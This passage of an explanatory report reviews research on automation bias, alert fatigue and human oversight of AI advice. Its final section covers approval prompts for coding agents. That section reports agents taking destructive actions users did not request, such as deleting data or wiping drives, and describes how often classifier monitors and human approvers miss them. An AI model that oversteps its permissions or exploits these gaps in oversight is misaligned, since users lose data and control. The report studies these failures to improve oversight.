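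Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested this in five hiring experiments with 1,403 participants. Each participant judged whether each of 16 applicants met a list of requirements for a management job at a car company. Half of the applicants did. Participants in the advice groups also saw the result of a supposed pre-screening, which was right for 75% of the applicants.

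The first two experiments varied the source of the advice and included no explanations. Participants did about equally well whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a colleague. Professional experience didn't protect people from wrong advice. Human resources employees were right about 68% of the time without advice but 56% of the time when the advice was wrong.

The other three experiments gave some participants explanations. In two of them, the software highlighted the words in the CV that had supposedly influenced the AI most. In the third, it showed a bar for each job requirement, coloured green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The last two columns combine participants with and without explanations.

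| Explanation tested | No advice | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Highlighted words, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Bars for each requirement | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points compared with no advice. Adding an explanation did not significantly change accuracy in any of the three experiments, and it did not significantly help when the advice was wrong. Participants with explanations did slightly better on average each time, so a small benefit is possible. But none of the groups reached 75%, the score they would have got by accepting every piece of advice.

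Removing the time limit made little difference, so lack of time does not seem to be the reason. Complexity does not fully explain it either, because the bars were much simpler than the highlighted words. When the AI rated an applicant with only green bars unsuitable, the error should have been obvious.

The bars did change how confident people felt. Without them, participants rated their confidence about 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the advice was right than when it was wrong, so they seem to have had some sense of when it was wrong. With the bars, the difference was about 0.05 points, and nearly all of the change came from greater confidence when the advice was wrong. This could do harm at work even if the recruiter's initial decision stays the same, because a more confident recruiter may be less likely to ask a colleague to look at the application.

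Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews produced the most favourable result for explanations, but even in that experiment, highlighting influential words did not reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

#### Heatmaps on X-rays

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 94 radiographers and students looked for injuries and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave one answer without AI, another after seeing a heatmap, and a third after seeing the AI's verdict and percentage confidence.

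The heatmap lowered people's accuracy on abnormal X-rays from about 66% to 58%, a statistically significant drop. Their accuracy then rose to 72% after they saw the AI's verdict. When the AI was right, the heatmap did not change average accuracy, so the improvement described earlier came only after the verdict.

A heatmap shows which area influenced the AI's conclusion but not what the conclusion was. A bright patch might mark a suspected fracture or an area that led the AI to classify the X-ray as normal. If it covered healthy bone, it could also draw attention away from a fracture elsewhere. This may be why the heatmaps failed while the chess signals, whose meaning the players knew, succeeded.

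These results may not apply to a hospital with a good AI and proper equipment. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and about 43% of participants used a mobile phone. Everyone saw the heatmap before the verdict, so the study can't show how the verdict would have worked alone. Part of the final improvement may also have come from looking at the images again.

### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

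Someone who sees a clear explanation may conclude that the AI is competent, even if she can't tell whether the explanation is correct. She may also feel that the AI is partly responsible for the decision, which gives her less reason to check. Matschak and colleagues tested for both effects in their experiment with car prices. About half of the participants saw how much features of the car had contributed to each recommendation. After the tasks, all participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

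The researchers' statistical model divides the link between perceived clarity and switching from a right answer to wrong advice into three parts:

−0.255 (directly) + 0.211 (through trust in the AI's competence) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer were less likely to adopt its mistakes, which fits the intended purpose of an explanation. But people who found it clearer also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both tendencies were associated with adopting more mistakes. Overall, people who found the AI clearer followed more wrong advice.

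Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can amplify over-reliance, but their evidence concerns how clear people thought the AI was, which the researchers didn't control. The explanations raised perceived clarity only modestly. The correlation between receiving explanations and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The causation could also run the other way, because participants who had often followed the AI might afterwards have described it as clear and competent to justify what they had done.

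Perceived clarity was associated almost equally with adopting right advice (total association 0.174) and wrong advice (0.173). People who found the AI clearer seem to have followed it more without being better at judging when it was right. Similarly, explanations in the hiring experiments did not make people noticeably better at spotting errors.

### Why a score is not a probability

An AI's scores are calibrated if they match how often the flagged problem turns out to be real. Of 100 alerts with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be real. Many systems display scores between 0 and 1, or percentages, that look like probabilities but are not calibrated. In the X-ray study, the AI gave one of its wrong diagnoses a confidence score of 99.3%. A calibrated system would be wrong about 7 times in 1,000 at that score, so finding such an error among only 21 examinations suggests poor calibration.

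A rank gives even less information about probability, because it only compares items with one another. The top alert on a quiet night may have almost no chance of being a real threat, while the thirtieth alert during a major attack may be real. An analyst who always investigates the top ten will investigate too many alerts on the quiet night and too few during the attack.

Developers can often correct a system's scores by comparing past scores with what turned out to be true. If 40 of 100 alerts with a score of 0.8 were real, the display should show 40% for such alerts. This requires reliable records of which alerts were real, because a correction based on analysts' past decisions can preserve their mistakes.

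The correction can also fail when prevalence changes. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on data in which half of the alerts are real. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that an alert is real. At a security centre where 1 alert in 10,000 is real, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.04%. An analyst who read 0.8 as the probability that the alert is real would overestimate it by a factor of about 2,000.

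Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. At that security centre, a program that gave every alert a probability of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which alerts to open.

### Matching the display to the cost of mistakes

Even a correct probability can mislead someone who doesn't know how high it should be before she acts. An analyst may close an alert with a 12% chance of being real because 12% sounds low. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display that gives a calibrated probability, a label for uncertainty and a recommendation based on the cost of each mistake. The recommendation follows the threshold rule given earlier, restated as the lowest probability at which an alert is worth investigating:

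cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so the analyst should investigate the alert with a 12% chance of being real.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated three displays using a public set of network data and two common kinds of classifier, logistic regression and random forest. The basic display led to an investigation when the raw score was at least 0.5. They assumed that analysts would investigate only at 0.7 or above when shown raw confidence scores, and would follow the 9% rule when shown the proposed display. They then totalled the errors, counting each miss as ten and each false alarm as one.

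| Classifier and display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, basic | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, basic | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

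The proposed display reduced the total cost by 83% for one classifier and 93% for the other. But no people took part, so the results show the effect of a lower threshold and better calibrated scores, not of a display. Analysts might ignore a recommendation to investigate something with a 12% chance of being real, especially if most such investigations find nothing. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 students and practitioners that could test this, but leave running it to future work.

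The results show that raw scores can be misleading. With logistic regression, the proposed rule caught 21,407 more attacks than the basic rule and raised 7,437 more false alarms. If it also flagged everything the basic rule did, about 74% of the extra alerts were attacks, even though the classifier had given all of them a raw score below 0.5. Attacks were very common in this data, so a centre where they are rare would get many more false alarms for each extra attack caught.

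The uncertainty label has a flaw that tests with analysts would probably have revealed. It marks an alert as highly uncertain when the probability is between 45% and 55%, but the threshold is 9%, so the difficult decisions are around 9%. An alert at 10% would be labelled "low uncertainty" even though a small error in the probability could change the recommendation. Chowdhury and Tanvir also include a safety rule under which analysts investigate highly uncertain alerts below the threshold, but it never applies because every highly uncertain alert has a probability of at least 45%.

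### Replacing the score with a simple category

A display can also help by leaving out detail that people use badly. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or refuse simplified versions of real loan applications, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. Some specialists worked without AI, some saw the AI's exact score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

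Hiding the exact score might help specialists approve loans that are worth approving but seem risky. For example, a specialist should approve a loan with a 55% chance of being repaid, since the bonus was the same for approving a good loan and refusing a bad one, but she may hesitate because 55% sounds risky. If the display truthfully shows only that the score is above 50%, she can't distinguish this loan from one with a 95% chance of repayment, so she is more likely to approve both.

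Specialists who saw a category split at 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw exact scores, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw exact scores. The other two thresholds worked less well, so simplification helped only when the threshold matched the decision. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered specialists a choice, over half preferred a simple category or no AI to the exact score.

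The gain came from better use of a good AI and does not show that people became better at catching its errors. The AI's score already reflected everything useful in the application, so the best strategy was to follow the 50% category every time. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the simpler display closed 40% of the gap between specialists with exact scores and an ideal decision-maker. That leaves a gap of about 6 points, because specialists still sometimes overrode advice they had no good reason to reject.

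A simple category would be riskier where people know something the AI does not. A loan officer who has learned that an applicant is about to lose her job should be more willing to overrule a score of 51% than one of 99%, but the category would hide the difference. A third category for scores close to the threshold, with an instruction to check the case carefully, would preserve some of this information.

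### Uncertain ranks and what lies below the cut-off

A ranked list can make tiny differences look important. Suppose two alerts have scores of 0.81 and 0.80, and random errors in each score have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the alert with the higher score has only about a 56% chance of belonging first. The list still puts that alert first, and Chun and Larrick's experiments suggest that people will favour it for being there.

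Designers can show such items as tied, or shuffle them so that the same kind of item does not always benefit from being first. They can also show a range, such as "between 3rd and 11th", though this adds something to read for every item, whereas shuffling takes none of the reviewer's time. None of the experiments above showed people how certain a rank was, so it is unclear whether reviewers would use that information.

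The same is true of telling reviewers what lies below the cut-off, the point where they stop reading or the software stops showing items. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of real cases below the cut-off is the sum of the probabilities of the items there. In the earlier list of 100 cases, the 80 below the top 20 had an average probability of 2.5%, so about two of them should be real.

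A display could show that about 2.5% of the remaining cases are real, which makes it sound safe to stop, or that about two of today's ten real cases are still unread, which makes stopping sound reckless. Both are accurate. The percentage is more useful for deciding whether to open one more case, and the count is more useful for judging what the organisation risks by leaving the rest unread. Showing only the percentage might strengthen the habit of treating unflagged items as safe.

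The probability of the next case matters more than the average when a reviewer is deciding whether to stop. Under the 9% rule, she should keep going until the next case falls below 9%. If her shift ends when the next case is at 15%, her manager could use the display as evidence that the team needs more time or staff.

These figures would be least reliable for new kinds of attack. If the AI wrongly gave several such attacks very low probabilities, the display would indicate that the unread alerts contained almost no attacks.

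## Do warnings, training and planted test cases keep reviewers alert?

Warnings can make reviewers check an AI's output more often, but they only sometimes reduce how many of its mistakes reviewers accept. Telling people they are responsible for the decision has had mixed results. Planted test cases, which airports use to check baggage screeners, can show who is missing things, but there is less evidence that they help people miss fewer things.

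### Do warnings stop people copying the AI's mistakes?

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with 616 participants in total. Participants judged from pictures of tissue whether each patient had an invented disease, which depended on whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested an answer for the first 60 pictures. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour (60% to 40%). The researchers then asked participants to classify 25 more pictures without the AI, to see whether they had picked up its bias.

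In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments used only a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often each group misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

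| Experiment and group | AI on | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the clearest support for warnings. The warning had a statistically significant but modest effect on error rates (p = 0.005, partial eta squared = 0.039). It explained about 4% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

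The paper's abstract states that stressing the AI's errors worked better than stressing its accuracy, but in the first experiment the groups that received these two messages did not differ significantly. In the third experiment, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and the gap between 15% and 24% after it was turned off was not significant either. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still offered some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. This is indirect evidence, and the warned group still made more than twice as many errors as those people.

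The warned group did better in every experiment, so warnings probably help a little. But the benefit while the AI was on ranged from 3 to 16 percentage points, and the same message produced gains of both 3 and 13 points.

Participants seemed to know in general that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about its accuracy estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. But they needed to know which recommendations to doubt. They would have learned this from a warning that the AI often misjudged pictures with a narrow majority of one colour, but the experiments did not test one.

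The task was also so easy that participants lost little by ignoring the AI. On a harder task, a general warning might lead people to reject good advice along with bad. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Warning recruiters or making them responsible

A warning can also increase checking without improving decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a dashboard experiment in which people picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The experiment appears to be the same one that Malin and colleagues later used to study ranked applicants.

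The researchers gave participants one of three instructions. The control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to justify it afterwards. Within each group, half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

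The error warning made participants check more. In the first task, warned participants opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, while the control group spent 15. But they chose no better, as the table shows.

| Instruction | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job | Rating of own decisions (1 to 5) |
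|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Error warning | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

None of the differences in correct choices was significant. But warned participants rated their own decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs, so an employer who asked staff whether the warning had helped would get a misleadingly favourable answer.

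The control group already made more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. Careful people may both read more and judge better, so making people open more pages might not improve their choices.

The responsibility instruction made people feel more responsible, but it did not significantly affect how much they checked or how well they chose. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt responsible too. They also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome. By contrast, Skitka and colleagues found in flight simulations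 that automation bias fell when participants were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. An employer could hold recruiters accountable by asking them to record what evidence they checked, though people may learn to fill in these records without checking anything.

Splitting the matching score into three ratings also had little effect. Participants who saw the ratings spent longer on the first screen (181 seconds compared with 106 in the first task), perhaps because they had three figures to read per applicant instead of one. But they did no more checking beyond that screen, and their choices were not significantly better. The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends showing data in less aggregated form to reduce automation bias and improve decisions.

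### Training people on the system's mistakes

Kupfer and colleagues describe several experiments on industrial process control in which participants saw the system fail during training and then relied on it less in the test. They also describe a flight simulation in which participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it. Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

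Relying less on an AI is not always better. Vicente and Matute note that a bad first impression of an AI can make people too reluctant to use it. A fair test of training would therefore need to include cases where the trainee is wrong and the AI is right. Training aimed at people's own prejudices may not help. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, taking a test of unconscious associations did not significantly change how closely people followed a biased AI.

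### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. As Vicente and Matute summarise it, providers will have to design these systems so that overseers can understand their strengths and limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to over-rely on AI. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

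The experiments above suggest that awareness of the AI's errors is not enough. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the warned participants who had the AI said they had noticed errors in its recommendations, yet the group still misclassified 32% of the pictures that the AI got wrong. Awareness also does little for the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study who said that fear of legal trouble would lead them to follow up on AI findings they doubted.

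Article 14 requires more than awareness. Reviewers must also be able to interpret and override the output, which gives them some of what they need. But Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. A company could show a warning on the login screen without learning whether its reviewers catch mistakes. To find out, it needs to record how they handle cases with known answers.

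### How airports plant fake threats

Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, so that the screeners examining the images see them as part of a real bag. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it had planted one. If it had, she examines the bag's image again without the fake. If not, staff search the bag. If she does not respond to a planted item in time, she gets a message that she missed it, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

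Real bombs are so rare that a screener might never see one, and people tend to miss rare targets. The system therefore gives screeners more targets to find. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, planted items appeared in 2.9% of bags, or about one in 35. The system also keeps a running miss rate for each screener. In the EU, those who score below a set level must have more training.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared screeners' scores on planted items with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items on average. A score one standard deviation higher on planted items was associated with almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. At that rate, a screener who would otherwise find 79% of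 real items would find about 85%.

These results show that planted items measure something relevant, but not that they make screeners more alert. Screeners found more of the planted items over the years, which may be because of experience, training or better hiring, or because they came to recognise the pictures. An airport could test the effect by switching off planted items on some randomly chosen lanes and comparing covert test results, although most airports would probably hesitate.

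### How many planted cases are enough?

A miss rate based on only a few cases depends heavily on luck. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance. They found that about 100 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the items were hard enough. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

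new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

With 400 items, k is 4 and the reliability rises from 0.7 to about 0.9. The researchers consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for an individual.

Screeners saw an average of 345 planted items in six months, so many of their scores were not reliable enough to justify penalties by this standard. The scores became less reliable as screeners improved, because when nearly everyone finds more than 90% of the items, the remaining differences are mostly luck. By the last six months of the study, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 items, and no screener had seen that many. The scores could still show whether the team as a whole was missing too much.

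The scores also covered only misses, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect score. The system could not count false alarms properly because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. An organisation that also plants harmless cases can calculate discrimination (d′) and response bias, and tell a careful reviewer from one who flags everything.

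### When reviewers recognise the fakes

Planted cases work less well if they look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examined 600 images from an airport's system. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the neatly arranged objects around it. About one image in six had such flaws. They affected about 45% of images in which the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with about 7% of those in which the threat was inside a bag.

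The researchers had 83 professional screeners search the images, and found that badly aligned threats were easier to detect, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. According to their model, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% if every threat had been well aligned, so the flaws made screeners look only slightly better than they were. The flaws might do more harm if screeners learned to search for them instead of for weapons, because real bombs would not have them. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend inserting threats into moderately full bags, where they look more natural.

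Even realistic planted threats can give screeners a false sense of safety. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted in it. Reviewers make a similar mistake when they treat an item as cleared because the AI didn't flag it. Buser and colleagues recommend regular covert tests because these lead screeners to expect real threats too.

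### Planting cases in an AI-assisted queue

The X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so the study did not test how planted cases would work alongside an AI. Evans and colleagues inserted known mammograms into a hospital's normal screening work, which suggests that the method is practical in medicine, but they were studying rare targets, not AI.

Planted cases can test for alert fatigue or over-reliance, depending on whether the AI's output is correct. A real threat with a correct flag tests for alert fatigue, because a reviewer who has stopped reading alerts will dismiss it. To test for over-reliance, an organisation has to plant cases where the AI is wrong. A hospital could use old scans with cancers that its AI failed to mark, like the 14 in Taib and colleagues' experiment. If it planted only cancers that the AI had marked, a radiologist who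 looked only at the marked areas could get a perfect score.

Suppose a security centre's filter passes 1,009 alerts a day to analysts, nine of them real, as in the earlier example. Planting 30 test alerts a day would raise the share that analysts should act on from 0.9% to 3.8%. The team would get 100 test cases in four days, whereas 100 real alerts would take about 11 days to arrive and might not have known answers. At two minutes each, the test alerts would add an hour of work a day. Because the test cases would be spread across the team, reliable scores for individual analysts would take much longer.

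A smaller caseload makes the wait even longer. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day, with planted cases at the airport's rate of 2.9%, would need about 14 weeks to see 100 of them. If all 100 were cancers the AI had missed, she would see far more AI errors than in normal practice. She might then search more carefully, but she might also stop trusting an AI that is usually right. Hospitals would also have to reveal each planted case before anyone phoned a patient or booked a biopsy.

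Staff may also lose trust in their employer. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If the scores are unreliable, this would punish some people for bad luck. Using the results first to find weaknesses in the team's work or in the AI would avoid that problem.

### Breaks, rotation and working without the AI

EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work, but the evidence for this limit is weak. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had screeners search simulated X-ray images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after 20 minutes of screening, while the other worked without breaks. Performance did not decline in either group, and breaks did not affect it.

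Results may differ at busy checkpoints. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of planted threats at airport checkpoints in which performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The two findings are compatible if the decline depends on workload as well as time spent working.

Neither study involved an AI. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with AI predictions, people who worked in short sessions were no less likely to follow wrong advice than those who worked in one long session. The airport screeners in the study of planted items rotated positions about every 20 minutes, but the study did not compare this with any other arrangement.

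Vicente and Matute's results suggest that switching off the AI from time to time would only partly protect reviewers' independent judgement. In their third experiment, unwarned participants' error rate on the critical pictures fell from 35% to 24% when they lost the AI's help, but people who had never had the AI were wrong 6% of the time.

This also complicates the earlier suggestion that employers measure over-reliance by hiding the AI's output on a random sample of cases. Staff who have absorbed an AI's bias will make some of its mistakes on the hidden cases too, so the employer would underestimate its influence. In this experiment, comparing the same people with and without the AI would suggest that it added about 11 percentage points to their error rate, while comparing them with people who had never used it gives about 31 points. Employers could detect these mistakes by using cases with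 known answers, and reviewers could then practise on the ones they had learned to get wrong.

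## What happens when people must approve an AI agent's actions?

When an AI agent has to ask before acting, people tend to approve nearly everything, including some actions they should stop. In the largest test described below, 1,053 people each saw one clearly dangerous request, and about six in seven approved it.

An approval prompt turns alert fatigue into over-reliance, because a tired reviewer clicks "approve" rather than "dismiss". Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy a project, and it requests permission to run tests, install a package and rename some files. Tired of alerts after forty sensible requests, she makes a commission error by approving the forty-first without reading it, and the agent deletes a folder that held the only copy of some data.

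### Choosing which actions to ask about

An agent that asks for approval of every action interrupts constantly, so most systems ask about only some actions. Choosing which ones is a form of prioritisation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement where fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Designers sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone.

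Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which it can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most other actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier that compares them with what the user asked for. The classifier's quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions.

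The second stage removes most false alarms but causes more misses. In a test on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second stage could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

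Most blocks may still be false alarms, as with the earlier security filter. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of the dangerous ones, only about one block in six would be correct. But the agent receives the blocks first and usually tries a safer approach. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so most false alarms lead to a retry and need little human attention.

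### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The method resembles planting threats in airport screening, except that each tester saw only one.

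Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table follows from the published counts.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers as a second check on the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it missed.

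About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This fits alert fatigue, whether testers had become habituated to the prompts or had learned that they were harmless. But each tester supplied only one result, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the command appeared, and testers who had reached 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

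Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have understood it. Others may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The testers had no stake in the code, so programmers working on their own projects might be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

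A more serious problem is that the comparison omits how often either side wrongly blocked safe commands. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure cannot supply the missing rate because it came from an earlier test on different actions. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans. A difference of 75 percentage points is still unlikely to disappear, but the size of the classifier's advantage in ordinary work is uncertain.

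#### Approvals in real use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. But an approval rate, like an override rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were right. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, so they don't accept everything it suggests. Plans are in ordinary language, appear less often than permission prompts, and concern what users want, which they know well. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. The contrast with permission prompts suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at finding dangerous mistakes in them.

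Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose the mode and may have used each for different work. A model graded the harm. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show the risk of either mode in general.

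### How developers decide what to approve

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast agent when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

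Practitioners check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This is a sensible way to divide attention if the prompt makes the risk visible, but it fails when a damaging command looks routine.

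These answers are self-reported and not entirely consistent. On another question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, compared with the 48% who said they read the requests carefully.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as evidence of a stable preference. People may keep approving actions because they are tired or facing a deadline. Systems that use learned deferral, described earlier, could make this mistake.

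Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers can inspect code after the agent has written it, but an approval prompt interrupts their other work and requires them to predict what a command will do.

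Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. This does not show that awareness makes people careless. Some may watch the agent work and rely on stepping in if needed, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

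Developers who inspected diffs (displays of which lines of code have changed) were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. These developers may simply be more careful people. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a reviewer something concrete to check, and propose that prompts preview what an action will change. They leave it to future studies to test whether such previews improve decisions.

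### When the prompt hides the damage

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that the content of approval prompts is as much a problem as their number. They analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some reports described confirmed damage, such as a wiped drive, and others described weaknesses that could lead to it.

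User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let actions run without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Even a user who reads the whole prompt will not know which files will change. Being well rested would not help, and approving the request is over-reliance only if the user had a practical way to find out more.

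The 105 reports do not show how often human review fails, because people post about disasters and rarely about an approval prompt that prevented one. Factors other than the user also contributed, with mistakes by the AI model playing a part in 168 reports and weaknesses in the software that runs the model's commands in 218.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that moves most of the user's review to the end of the agent's work. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files, then shows them to the user to accept or discard. It interrupts her during the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer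 interruptions.

Reviewing actual changes should be easier than predicting them from a command. But if the final review is long and the changes are nearly always harmless, people may learn to click through it too.

### Can people write the rules in advance?

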